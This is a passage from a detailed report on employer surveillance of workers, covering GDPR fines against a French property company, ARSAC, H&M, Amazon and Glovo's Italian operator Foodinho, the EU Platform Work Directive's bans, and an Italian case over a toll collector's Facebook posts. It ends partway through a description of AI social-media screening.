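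Much less is known about monitoring outside work. In autumn 2022, Kristen Harknett and Daniel Schneider of the Shift Project, a research group that surveys hourly workers, questioned 10,000 retail and food service workers at 140 US employers. In the initial findings, reported by Bernhardt and colleagues, about 80% said their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work, and nearly 25% thought it at least somewhat likely that their employer was monitoring them outside work.

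That 25% measures what workers believe. Some may have been wrong, and employers may have tracked others without their knowledge, so the true share could be higher or lower. The researchers recruited workers through Facebook advertisements, which may have attracted those with stronger views. The belief still matters, because someone who thinks the boss is reading their posts may stop writing them, even if nobody is looking.

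For *Surveillance and the future of work*, Vitak and Zimmer surveyed 645 US adults in autumn 2020 about monitoring that reaches into the home. All had worked from home during the pandemic. Participants judged hypothetical cases that varied in the data collected, the purpose, who could see the data, and how long the monitoring would last. Their opinions depended heavily on these details, and women found several kinds of data collection more concerning and less appropriate than men did. The survey helps to show which monitoring workers find unacceptable, but it can't show how that monitoring affects them.

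### What 25 workers can show

In October 2026 a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, a report based on the experience of 25 workers in the state. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, writes that their industries included healthcare, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning, sanitation and hospitality. The report warns that some systems continue to collect data outside working hours. It also describes workers who lost their jobs and had no clear person to complain to.

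Testimony like this is good evidence that a practice exists and of how workers experience it. Workers can describe things that no employer would report in a survey, such as a dismissal that nobody would explain. But twenty-five accounts can't show how common these practices are, so Lansing's conclusion that such systems are "widespread across industries" needs support from larger surveys. The coalition also wants stricter rules than the laws California recently passed, so it had a reason to look for the worst cases.

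Workers also can't always see what a system does. Víctor Sánchez, who leads the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, one of the organisations in the coalition, was most alarmed by the secret tracking of workers' emotional states. An employee can see a camera and may hear a manager comment on their mood, but someone would have to examine the system or its records to find out whether software infers emotions from the video. Similarly, the researchers who tested the nine monitoring apps had to intercept the apps' traffic.

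The research on stress can't fill this gap either. Siegel and colleagues included only monitoring in a working context, and König still calls for studies that follow people over time. To isolate the effect of off-duty monitoring, researchers would need to compare people in the same job, some tracked only on shift and others also tracked after work, and follow both groups for months. An employer that secretly tracks people after work is unlikely to volunteer for such a study, but regulators can demand its files.

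## European fines over home working and private-life files

Data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce the GDPR in each EU country, can demand an employer's files, inspect its premises and fine it. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Between 2020 and 2025, the authorities fined four employers in decisions that did not depend on AI: a French property company that took screenshots of home workers' computers, an Italian public agency that located its staff when they clocked in, Amazon's French warehouse company, and the clothing chain H&M, whose managers kept notes on employees' illnesses and families.

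### What an employer has to show

Regulators can fine an employer for missing one GDPR requirement even if it meets most of the others. They usually check the requirements in roughly the order below.

The employer must settle on a specific and legitimate purpose before it collects any data, and it can't later use the data for something incompatible with that purpose. Petro Guyvan's employer, which used billing records to track him, would have had trouble meeting these requirements.

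Monitoring also needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. The article lists six, including the worker's consent, a legal duty, a task in the public interest and the employer's legitimate interests. Consent is rarely valid at work because the person must be able to refuse without suffering for it, and few employees can be sure of that. Private employers therefore mostly rely on legitimate interests. They must have a real interest, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and the workers' rights must not outweigh it. That last test depends heavily on what workers could reasonably expect. Public bodies can't use this ground for their official tasks, so they normally have to point to a law. Article 9 generally bans processing information about health or religion, with a limited list of exceptions.

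Necessity is often the hardest requirement to satisfy. The UK regulator, which applies a very similar law, gives the example of senior managers who want to use automatic webcam images to check that remote staff have started work. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the regulator considers this likely to be unlawful because the employer could check when people logged on and ask them about any discrepancies.

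Even when an employer has a valid legal ground for monitoring, data minimisation limits how much it may collect and keep. In 2024 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, applied this rule to Cosmospace, an online clairvoyance company that recorded its staff's phone calls in full, partly for training. The CNIL thought occasional random recordings would be enough for training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Overview of the CNIL's enforcement actions in 2024* (2025).

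Before monitoring starts, the employer must tell workers what it will collect, why, on which legal ground and for how long. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for workers, the employer must also carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and ways to reduce them. European regulators treat employees as vulnerable for this purpose because they depend on the employer, so systematic monitoring of staff usually requires an assessment.

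Article 88 lets EU countries add more specific rules for employment, by law or through collective agreements, so the same monitoring can be easier to defend in one country than in another.

### Screenshots of home workers

In December 2024 the CNIL fined a small French property company €40,000. The company used monitoring software on the computers of some remote employees from September 2021 to October 2022, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). Botchorichvili, in *France*, identifies the software as Time Doctor, whose maker also produces one of the nine apps that researchers tested in 2026.

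The software recorded employees as inactive when they had not touched the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. Employees who could not justify the inactive time, and did not make it up, lost pay. The software also measured how long they spent on websites the company labelled productive or unproductive, and took screenshots at intervals that managers chose case by case. In the office, two cameras continuously recorded images and sound at people's desks and in break areas, and supervisors could watch live on a phone.

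The company wanted to count working hours, measure productivity and prevent theft, which are ordinary aims for an employer. But the CNIL found that permanent, automatic monitoring interfered too much with employees' rights for the company to rely on legitimate interests, and that nothing exceptional justified it. Employees could not reasonably have expected such monitoring, and the screenshots could capture private information.

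The CNIL also found that the inactivity counter did not reliably count working hours. Such counters miss phone calls, for example. An employer can hardly show that a counter is necessary for measuring working hours if it doesn't measure them reliably.

The company also broke several other rules. It filmed people constantly, with sound, which was far more than it needed to do to prevent theft. It told employees about the software only orally and announced the cameras with a sign on one door. It did no impact assessment. Several people shared one administrator account for the monitoring data, so nobody could trace who had looked at an employee's screenshots.

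Clearer notice would not have made the company's monitoring lawful, because the monitoring had no legal ground. Under a notice law like New York's, a clear written warning would have solved much of the problem. The CNIL fined the employer, which had chosen the settings, so a vendor can go on selling a feature that many of its European customers would struggle to use lawfully.

### Clocking in from a bed and breakfast

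ARSAC, an agricultural development agency owned by the Italian region of Calabria, monitored its home workers much less closely, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, still fined it €50,000. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 marzo 2025* (2025) describes the case in detail.

About 100 of ARSAC's 540 employees worked remotely under individual agreements that named the places where they could work. They clocked in and out with an app called Time Relax, which registered remote working time only if it had permission to read the device's location. ARSAC compared the location with the places in the agreement. It also spot-checked a random sample of home workers. An inspector phoned the employee during agreed contact hours, asked them to clock out and in again, and had them confirm by email where they were.

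One employee clocked out at 9:29 and back in at 9:30 during such a check. The app located her 40 to 50 kilometres from the nearest address in her agreement, and she said she was working from a bed and breakfast. ARSAC opened disciplinary proceedings. She complained to the Garante, and a department of the Italian prime minister's office reported the agency separately.

ARSAC had a more thoughtful defence than the French company. It said that the app read employees' locations only when they clocked in or out and did not store the coordinates, and that employees had consented. The unions had approved the scheme, and ARSAC had discussed it with its data protection officer. It argued that it needed employees' locations to keep them safe and to protect confidential data, for instance from open wi-fi networks.

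The Garante rejected all of this, mainly because of the purpose of the monitoring. Under Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970, employers may use technology that allows remote monitoring only for organisational or production needs, safety at work or the protection of company property, and only after a set procedure that involves the unions. Monitoring may be a side effect of such a system but not its aim. ARSAC used employees' locations to check directly whether they were obeying their home-working agreements. The Garante held that a union can't authorise that aim, so the union agreement was necessary but not enough to make the scheme lawful.

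The workers' consent was not valid, as is usually the case in employment, because of the imbalance of power between employer and worker. The Garante said that ARSAC could have protected confidential data by giving staff instructions, and checked their work through periodic reports or meetings about their goals. The agency had collected more data than it needed, had not properly informed its staff and had made no impact assessment.

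ARSAC argued that it had disciplined the woman for what she said on the phone, not because of the location data. But the inspector had asked her to clock in after she mentioned the discrepancy, and the disciplinary letter expressly cited the location. Because ARSAC had collected the data unlawfully, it could not use them against her.

The result depends a good deal on Italian law. Italy defines this form of remote work as having no precise constraints of time or place, which makes it hard to argue that an employer needs to check where employees are. In a country with neither such a definition nor a ban on direct remote monitoring, a regulator would have to weigh twice-daily location readings against the employer's reasons for them. The employer might win, particularly if it had to keep certain data within the country.

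### Can national rules or collective agreements lower protection?

Italy used the discretion that Article 88 allows to protect workers more strictly. In two disputes from Germany, the EU Court of Justice, which has the final word on the meaning of the GDPR, decided that neither a country nor an employer and its works council (a body elected by employees) could use that discretion to reduce workers' protection.

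The first dispute, C-34/21, came from Hesse, where schools streamed lessons live during the pandemic. The education ministry required consent from pupils or their parents but not from teachers. It relied on a state law that allowed the use of employees' data where necessary for the employment relationship. A committee representing the teachers objected.

In March 2023 the Court held that a national rule counts as "more specific" under Article 88 only if it adds something to the GDPR's general rules and contains concrete safeguards for workers' dignity and rights. The safeguards must cover matters such as transparency and monitoring at work. Courts must set aside a rule that merely repeats the GDPR's conditions, unless it qualifies as a legal ground in another way. The judgment also cast doubt on a nearly identical provision in German federal law, which most German employers were using.

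In case C-65/23, a company moved staff data to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, in 2017. Its agreement with the works council covered names, work contact details and a few similar items. The company also sent salaries, home addresses, dates of birth, marital status, and social security and tax numbers to its American parent company. The chair of the works council sued for €3,000 in damages.

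In December 2024 the Court ruled that a collective agreement must respect all the core rules of the GDPR, including those on legal grounds, minimisation and sensitive data. The parties to the agreement have some freedom to decide what is necessary, but a court must be able to review their decision fully. Works councils bargain with employers, and the Court would not let them trade away an individual's data rights. Employers had argued that people who know the workplace are best placed to strike the balance. That argument has some merit, because a works council understands a company's systems better than a judge does.

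In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee only €200 for losing control over the data that the company had sent beyond what the agreement allowed.

### H&M's notes on its staff

The clearest file on workers' private lives in these cases came from conversations at H&M's service centre in Nuremberg. The data protection authority in Hamburg, where the responsible H&M company had its registered office, fined the company €35.3 million in October 2020 and described the facts in a press release.

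From at least 2014, H&M team leaders held a "Welcome Back Talk" with employees who returned from holiday or sick leave, even after short absences. They often recorded what employees did on holiday, along with their symptoms and diagnoses. Some managers learned more in casual conversations, from harmless details to family problems and religious beliefs. They stored some of this on a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read it. Some entries were very detailed and followed a person's problems over time. H&M used the notes, together with close evaluations of people's work, to build profiles and make decisions about their employment.

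An employer can have a good reason to speak to someone who has been ill, for example to adjust their duties. That might justify a note that the person can't lift heavy boxes for a month, but it doesn't require a diagnosis or an account of a family argument. Data on health and religion also fall under the Article 9 ban. Far fewer than 50 people need to read such notes to arrange a return to work. The employees had no reason to think that a chat in the corridor would end up in a file that influenced their careers.

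The notes came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error made the drive accessible to the whole company for several hours and newspapers reported it. The Hamburg authority ordered H&M to freeze the contents and hand them over, received about 60 gigabytes and interviewed witnesses. The company's management apologised and agreed to compensate the employees. It also appointed a data protection coordinator and promised better protection for whistleblowers.

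Monitoring software would not have recorded a family problem in this way, because the employees told their managers about it themselves. Laws that cover only electronic monitoring or AI might not apply to this practice, but the GDPR does because it covers personal data stored on a computer, regardless of who entered it.

### Amazon's scanners before two authorities

Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, gives each warehouse worker a handheld scanner for storing, picking and packing goods. Amazon used the data from each scan to produce indicators of each worker's work quality, productivity and inactivity. In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million (CNIL, *Employee monitoring*, 2024). The CNIL accepted that the company's business needs could justify the scanner system, but objected to three of the indicators and to how long Amazon kept all of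 the indicators.

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found all three indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, summarises the ruling, and PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, describes it in more detail.

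| Indicator | Why the CNIL rejected it | Why the court accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun": less than 1.25 seconds between two scans when storing items | It monitored every storage movement to the second | It flagged possible mistakes in one task and did not force anyone to work at a certain speed |
| "Idle time": scanner unused for ten minutes or more | Workers might have to justify any interruption | It ignored shorter pauses and did not affect legal breaks |
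| "Latency under ten minutes": scanner unused for one to ten minutes | It measured even very short interruptions | It covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |

The CNIL and the court applied the same legitimate interests test. The CNIL reasoned that Amazon did not need these three indicators because it already had many real-time ones, and it gave weight to the constant pressure on workers to account for their time. The court looked more narrowly at when each indicator was triggered and what Amazon did with it. It concluded that the indicators went no further than Amazon's interests required and did not excessively affect private life or healthy working conditions.

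The CNIL and the court also seem to have understood the latency indicator differently. In its public statement, the CNIL describes it as covering interruptions of one to ten minutes on the main warehouse tasks. According to PPC Land, the court relied on the indicator covering only the minutes around breaks. If so, the ruling does not give employers general permission to log every two-minute pause, which could reveal how often someone goes to the toilet.

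The court upheld the finding that Amazon had breached data minimisation, and called the breach serious negligence. Amazon kept all the indicators for every worker for 31 days and used them for purposes including reassigning people, coaching, planning and weekly appraisals. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the employer, and Amazon could not show why it needed each indicator for the whole period. The CNIL had suggested that supervisors could use real-time data for immediate help and weekly totals for appraisals.

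Amazon had not contested some smaller breaches. Until April 2020 it had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data. It had also not properly informed people about its security cameras, and had protected the video software with a weak password that several users shared.

Employers who use inactivity timers on home workers may now cite the ruling, since ten minutes without a scan resembles ten minutes without a key press. The comparison is limited because scanning makes up most of the work on these warehouse tasks, whereas many office jobs involve much besides typing. The property company also deducted pay and took screenshots, which the Conseil d'État did not have to judge. Still, the CNIL decided the property case a year before the ruling, and it will probably have to look more closely at how a timer works in practice before it condemns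 one.

### Do the fines deter employers?

| Employer | What set off the case | Time to the decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| French property company | Complaints in 2022 | About two years | €40,000 |
| ARSAC | An employee's complaint and a report from a government department | Unknown: the Garante removed the dates from the published decision | €50,000 |
| H&M | A technical error and press reports in October 2019 | One year | €35.3 million |
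| Amazon France Logistique | Press reports, followed by inspections in November 2019; also complaints | Four years from inspection to fine, six to the court ruling | €32 million, cut to €15 million |

The largest fines were small relative to the size of the companies that paid them. The law firm BCLP (2024) put Amazon's original fine at 3% of its turnover in France. That implies a turnover of about €1.1 billion, which is probably the figure for the warehouse company alone. The reduced fine is about 1.4% of the same turnover. The original €32 million was less than a hundredth of 1% of the Amazon group's worldwide sales, which were about $470 billion in 2021. H&M's fine was under 0.2% of its group's annual sales. But H&M had monitored several hundred people, so the fine came to tens of thousands of euros for each of them, which is surely more than the notes were worth to the company.

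ARSAC's fine was much smaller per person, at about €500 for each worker it located, and Italian law allowed it to settle by paying half within 30 days. Smaller fines like these are more typical. The property company's €40,000 fine ranks 44th among the 213 employment fines listed by Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, so about four in five are no larger.

In France, the CNIL imposed 83 sanctions in 2025, with fines totalling nearly €487 million, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). Hogan Lovells calculates that 98% of that money came from two decisions against Google and Shein, which had nothing to do with employment. The CNIL often punishes employers, but rarely with large fines. L&E Global's *France* (2026) reports that sixteen of the sanctions were for unlawful cameras in workplaces, with fines of between €5,000 and €100,000. Even if all sixteen employers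 had been fined €100,000, the total would have been only about a third of 1% of the year's fines.

The CNIL imposes most of its sanctions under a simplified procedure (67 of 83 in 2025). A single official can decide these cases without a public hearing, which helps the authority handle far more of them. But fines can't exceed €20,000, and the CNIL can't publish the sanctions, as the National Law Review explains. An employer sanctioned this way has little reason to fear for its reputation, and its competitors learn only what the CNIL says about such cases in general. The CNIL did publish its decision in the property case, without naming the company, partly to inform other employees who might be monitored in similar ways.

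Employers often stop a practice before the decision, so delay prolongs it less than the table suggests. The property company last used the software in October 2022, two years before its fine. ARSAC switched off the location function and suspended the disciplinary case after the Garante opened proceedings. In these cases the investigation probably helped the workers more than the fine. Delay does more harm when the employer contests the case and continues the practice. Amazon's workers waited six years to learn which of the indicators were lawful.

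The fine goes to the state, and workers receive none of it. Those who want compensation must usually sue for it, though H&M's payments to its staff were an exception. One worker got €200 after a dispute that reached the EU Court of Justice, which is unlikely to encourage many others to sue.

A more serious weakness is that authorities learned of all four cases only after an outsider or an employee noticed something. The same happened at La Samaritaine, a Paris department store that installed hidden cameras in two of its stockrooms in August 2023, after a rise in thefts. The cameras looked like smoke detectors and could record sound. Employees found them, and the store removed them in September. The CNIL's *Hidden cameras* (2025) explains that a press article alerted the authority in November 2023 and a complaint followed. The CNIL fined the store €100,000 in September 2025.

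ARSAC's staff had to tap a button that asked for their location, but workers may never notice software that runs silently. H&M's managers kept their notes for at least five years before a technical error exposed them. Workers can't complain about monitoring they don't notice, so authorities have to inspect employers on their own initiative. The CNIL included the monitoring of home workers in its inspection programme for 2022. According to Edi-mag's *Le télétravail au programme des contrôles de la CNIL* (2023), inspectors found that in many cases employers had recorded screenshots, typed text or visited websites without the employees' knowledge. In summer 2023 the CNIL was still working on those files and had not decided on any sanctions.

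## Delivery riders tracked off shift

In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi was fatally injured in a road accident in Florence while delivering food for the app Glovo. Two days later, Glovo's system sent his account a message saying it had been deactivated because he had broken the terms and conditions. Newspapers reported the message, and the Garante sent inspectors to Foodinho, the Milan company that runs Glovo in Italy.

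The Garante's inspectors visited Foodinho three times between December 2022 and July 2023. *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) reports their findings and fines the company €5 million. The case concerned 36,545 riders, everyone who had delivered at least one order since January 2022. The riders' app had sent their location to outside companies when the riders were not working, which was one of many breaches.

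### What the app sent, and when

Glovo's riders book shifts, which the company calls slots. Foodinho told the inspectors that it tracked riders only during a slot, including when the app was in the background. But the app also contained other companies' software, which received data separately.

| Recipient | Purpose | Data about the rider |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Maps in the app | Position, at short intervals |
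| Braze | Service messages and marketing | Courier number, email address, phone number, precise position |
| mParticle | Choosing which riders should get a message | Courier number, last known position, behaviour in the app |
| Google Firebase | Reports on app crashes | Courier number, device details, city and country, actions in the app |

The Garante found that Google Maps and Braze systematically received riders' positions outside their slots without the riders' knowledge. They received them when the app was in the background and, until at least 22 August 2023, even when it was not active. On that date Foodinho corrected a setting that had let Braze's software collect riders' precise positions permanently. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* gives August 2023 as the end of all off-shift tracking, but the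 decision applies that date only to the inactive app and treats the background collection as still going on in November 2024.

Foodinho said it received the off-shift positions from Google Maps but did not use them, and the decision contains no evidence that it used them against a rider. The Garante objected that the company could have used them at any time. Not using the data was also no defence under the principle of data minimisation.

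### How tracking outlasts a shift

A phone's operating system asks whether an app may read the phone's location, typically offering a choice between "while using the app" and "all the time". Riders could hardly refuse, because Foodinho's system automatically removed riders from their slot if they turned location off. The company's servers register when a slot ends, but the permission on the phone stays in place until the rider withdraws it.

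After a rider leaves an app's screen, the app can keep reading the phone's location through a background service, a part of the program that continues to run. If the app has the "all the time" location permission, the operating system can also restart it after it has stopped running, for instance when the phone has moved a certain distance.

Most of the off-shift data in this case left the phone through the outside companies' software development kits, ready-made code that developers add to an app. A kit shares the app's permissions, so a rider who lets Glovo read their location also lets Braze's code read it. Foodinho reported that one setting in mParticle's kit let it collect a rider's location at any time, as long as the rider had granted the app permission. Foodinho discovered some of these data flows only when it prepared its answers for the Garante.

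Riders saw very little of this. Phones can show a location symbol and list the apps that have recently used the location, but the list would name the Glovo app, not the companies whose code it contained. Foodinho stated in its privacy notice that it received a rider's position only during their delivery hours. When the inspectors checked in July 2023, the app's link to the privacy policy didn't work. Riders could have withdrawn the app's location permission after every shift and granted it again before the next, but nobody had given them a reason to do so.

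*Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights*, published by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, describes how outside investigators found the tracking. They posed as a courier, ran the app on a special version of Android that let them inspect its hidden behaviour, and analysed its network traffic. The researchers who tested nine monitoring apps in 2026 intercepted traffic in a similar way.

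The Garante ordered Foodinho to switch off GPS when the app is in the background and to display an icon whenever GPS is on. Taken literally, the first order would also stop tracking during some deliveries, because a rider who opens another app for directions puts the Glovo app in the background.

### Scores and blocked accounts

Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score" that decided who could book slots first. Booking opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m. The score covered the rider's last 28 days of using the platform and had four parts, whose weights varied by city. In Florence they were:

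- orders delivered: 45%
- customer ratings: 33%
- work during high-demand hours, generally Saturday and Sunday dinner: 17%
- missed slots: 5%

Each part ran from 0 to 5, and the system stretched the riders' results to fill that range. If the lowest customer rating in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.5 got:

5 × (4.5 − 4) ÷ (5 − 4) = 2.5

If this rider had the best results in Florence for orders and missed slots but never worked weekend dinners, the score would be 0.45 × 5 + 0.33 × 2.5 + 0.17 × 0 + 0.05 × 5, or about 3.3. With the top result for weekend dinners, it would be about 4.2. A rider who kept weekend evenings free for family would therefore have a lower priority for every other slot too. The calculation is a weighted average and doesn't require AI, though the real system also gave recent days more weight and rescaled the total.

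Foodinho argued that riders freely chose when to work, but the Garante found that some slots in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so riders with low scores lost work. In November 2023 a Palermo court had already ruled that three of the four scoring criteria, all except customer ratings, were discriminatory.

The system also blocked accounts automatically, for example when a rider held too much cash from customers or a document had expired. In 2022, Foodinho recorded 53,861 blocks and deactivated 6,369 accounts. Deactivation was usually permanent. Riders had six days to respond before it took effect, and the company said its staff reviewed each case.

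To prove this, Foodinho submitted an expert report. The Garante noticed that the expert had searched only for deactivations linked to an employee's email address, so the search could not have found any that the system had carried out alone. It concluded that the score, the assignment of orders, the blocks and some deactivations were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Even when a contract makes such decisions necessary, a company must let people give their side, contest the result and have a human step in. Foodinho had not made proper arrangements for this. Riders could complain about customer ratings in general, but they could not see which order a bad rating came from.

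A manual step made little difference in Galassi's case. An employee deactivated his account by hand after the accident, reportedly to stop anyone else from using it. The list of possible reasons did not include death, so the employee chose "other". The system then sent the standard message it sent after every change of status. Foodinho called this human error, but the system had worked as designed.

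### Foodinho's defence

Foodinho argued that only the Spanish authority could judge a platform owned by Glovo's Spanish company. The Garante replied that Foodinho signed the riders' contracts and was responsible for their data in Italy.

The company also said that the Garante was punishing it twice, since the authority had already fined it over its algorithms in 2021. That fine was €2.6 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra. A Milan court annulled it, but Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in 2023, and the fine became final when Foodinho did not pursue the case. The Garante held that the new case concerned later and partly different practices, and treated the earlier case as a reason for a higher fine because Foodinho had changed little since.

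Foodinho's most important argument was that its riders are self-employed, so it could rely on their consent to marketing messages, and Italy's limits on remote monitoring of employees did not apply. The Garante answered that the usual objection to relying on consent at work also applies to self-employed riders. Italian law also extends employees' protections to people whose work is organised by a platform. In a country without that extension, Foodinho's argument might have worked against national employment rules, but not against the GDPR, which also protects self-employed people.

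Foodinho stressed its good faith and made some changes during the investigation. It stopped sending some data, removed "bad rating" from the possible reasons for a block, and restricted access to a live map that had let staff of Glovo companies in other countries see Italian riders' positions. It isn't clear whether Foodinho appealed against the 2024 decision or settled by paying half the fine. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the deadline for complying with most of the orders was extended from 60 to 150 days.

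The fine is the fourth largest listed in Enforcement Tracker for employment, but it comes to only about €137 per rider. The orders to change the system probably matter more to the company.

### Article 7, item by item

The EU published its Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) on 11 November 2024, two days before the Garante's decision, as Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) points out. The directive covers people who work through platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 7 forbids platforms to do six things with automated monitoring or decision-making systems:

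1. Process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this one has no exception for medical or safety reasons.
2. Process data about private conversations, including those with other platform workers or their representatives. Foodinho kept chats between riders and its support staff for 36 months. Those are probably not private conversations, so the GDPR's limits on storage would still have to deal with them.
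3. Collect any personal data while the person is neither offering nor performing platform work. Waiting for an order with the app switched to "available" counts as offering work, but going home after a slot does not.
4. Process data to predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union, bargaining collectively or going on strike.
5. Infer sensitive characteristics, including ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, union membership and sexual orientation.
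6. Identify a person by comparing their biometric data with a database of many people.

The bans apply from the start of recruitment. Neither the worker's consent nor a good business reason exempts a platform from them. Data protection authorities enforce them, and fines can be as high as under the GDPR.

The third ban fits the Foodinho case best, since a regulator would only have to show that the platform collected data off shift. Article 7 also covers automated systems that support decisions affecting workers in any way. If an app uses riders' positions to assign orders, the platform would therefore have a weak argument that the app's map or messaging tool is not a monitoring system.

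The sixth ban, by contrast, would probably not have helped Foodinho's riders. The company asked them for selfies and used facial recognition to compare each selfie with the rider's own identity document. The directive still allows this kind of one-to-one check if it is otherwise lawful. The Garante banned the practice because no Italian law authorised it.

The directive's articles on scores and blocks give workers a right to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend an account, so Foodinho's automatic blocks would not comply.

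### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). On 1 December, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth is apparently Lithuania, which is listed with those three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444.

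Simet and Bacciarelli write that about half of the 24 countries that had not yet passed a law were debating one, while France was still drafting. In Germany, the chamber that represents the states had recently been asking the government for a draft, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). No government voted against the directive in October 2024, and only Germany abstained, according to *Zero for 27* (2026), on the blog Thoughts of a European.

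Because a directive binds governments, not private companies, a rider in the 23 late countries generally can't sue a private platform for breaking Article 7. But courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the GDPR still applies.

### Why only platform workers have these bans

Platform companies have unusually good reasons to collect data. An office employer can manage without its employees' location, but a delivery app can hardly match riders with orders without knowing where the riders are. A platform can therefore usually justify some tracking under a general test of necessity, which makes a clear rule about when tracking must stop especially useful.

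Foodinho tried to avoid Italy's monitoring rules by calling its riders self-employed, and other platforms could do the same wherever national rules protect only employees. The directive removes that incentive by applying the bans to everyone who works through a platform.

Extending the third ban to all employees would be difficult. An app records exactly when a rider is available, but a salaried engineer may answer emails at nine in the evening or be on call all weekend. A law for everyone would need exceptions and a definition of working time that fits such jobs. General tests are more flexible, but they can leave a case open for years, as Amazon's warehouse workers found.

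This difficulty doesn't apply to predicting union activity or processing private conversations, which are no more necessary in a warehouse than on a delivery app. Ordinary employees have some protection because Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveal union membership, but it doesn't explicitly mention strike predictions. The main reason for the difference seems to be political. The EU set out to regulate platforms, and the directive's main provision is a presumption that people whose work a platform controls are its employees. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers.

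## Screening social media and private messages

Employees who don't work through a platform depend on the GDPR and national law to protect their private conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied both in a May 2025 case that did not involve AI. It fined Autostrade per l'Italia, the country's largest motorway operator, €420,000 for disciplining a toll collector over Facebook posts and private chats that other people had passed to the company.

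### A toll collector's posts about trees

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 21 maggio 2025* (2025) quotes much of what the employee wrote. On 16 January 2024 she posted a photo of felled trees on Facebook, with a comment about trees being cut down at night outside a toll station. Five days later she posted pictures of a motorway embankment where, she wrote, "innocent trees" used to live. Neither post named Autostrade. In Messenger chats that month she disagreed with a representative of the conservation group WWF about the felling, and said she hoped money had nothing to do with his position. In February she told some colleagues on WhatsApp that she was only behaving as Autostrade's own website asked people to.

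The company got all of this from other people, not by monitoring her. A colleague who was her Facebook friend sent screenshots of the posts to local management. The WWF representative forwarded the Messenger chat, and one of the colleagues forwarded the WhatsApp message. Autostrade quoted all three in disciplinary letters in February and March 2024, and then dismissed her. The letters also accused her of, among other things, calling the police while the trees were coming down and using her work email as president of a private association. She challenged the dismissal in a court in Trani and complained separately to the Garante.

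### Why "we didn't go looking" failed

Autostrade argued that it had played no "active role" because the material had reached it without its seeking it out. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal ground. It also said that receiving a screenshot is not one of the "investigations" into workers' opinions that Italy's Workers' Statute forbids employers to carry out.

The Garante accepted that Autostrade had not searched for the posts and was not to blame for what others sent. But the GDPR covers any operation on personal data, including quoting a screenshot in a disciplinary letter, so once Autostrade chose to use the material, it had to justify doing so.

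Autostrade said its lawyers had carefully weighed the interests on both sides, but it produced nothing to show what they had considered. The Garante concluded that the company had treated the material as usable just because third parties had supplied it. The toll collector had no reason to expect that her employer would read these chats. Autostrade could also have taken a less intrusive approach by basing its case on the police call and other facts it already knew.

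The private messages had even stronger protection. Italy's constitution guarantees the secrecy of correspondence, and the Constitutional Court confirmed in 2023 that this includes WhatsApp. In February 2025 Italy's highest court held that an employer had violated the secrecy of a WhatsApp chat between colleagues, even though it had learned of the chat from one of the participants.

The Garante also rejected Autostrade's reading of the Workers' Statute. The company had compared the posts with a police report, but the Garante considered that the statute's ban covers information an employer receives passively, at least if the employer then checks it and uses it for discipline. The employee's opinions about trees had no bearing on her ability to collect tolls.

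The Garante's decision is weak where it infers that the Facebook profile was closed because a Facebook friend had passed on the posts, since a friend can copy a public post too. The outcome probably didn't depend on this inference, because the Garante also held that making a post public does not permit every use of it. The same point appears in the English summary published by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, *The Italian SA imposes fines of 420 000 EUR on Autostrade* (2025). A code of conduct that the Garante approved in 2024 applies this principle to recruitment. Employment agencies may not normally read a candidate's profile just because it is public. They must first check that the network is a professional one, and may then use only information relevant to the job.

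According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *WhatsApp, social media and employee rights*, Italian judges may consider evidence even if an employer processed it unlawfully, so the court in Trani could still uphold the toll collector's dismissal. The firm describes her messages as defamatory, but the passages that the Garante quotes read more like an argument about trees.

### How commercial screening works

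Autostrade depended on people who could already see the posts. American employers can pay a company to search instead. Fama and Ferretly are two of the better-known firms that use AI to check the social media of job applicants and employees. Their products differ in detail, but the process is broadly the same:

1. The employer supplies a name and usually some other details, such as an email address, a location, past employers or schools. Software searches for accounts that could belong to this person and estimates how well each one matches.
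2. It collects public posts from those accounts, often going back years, along with images, comments and sometimes posts by others that the person has liked or shared.
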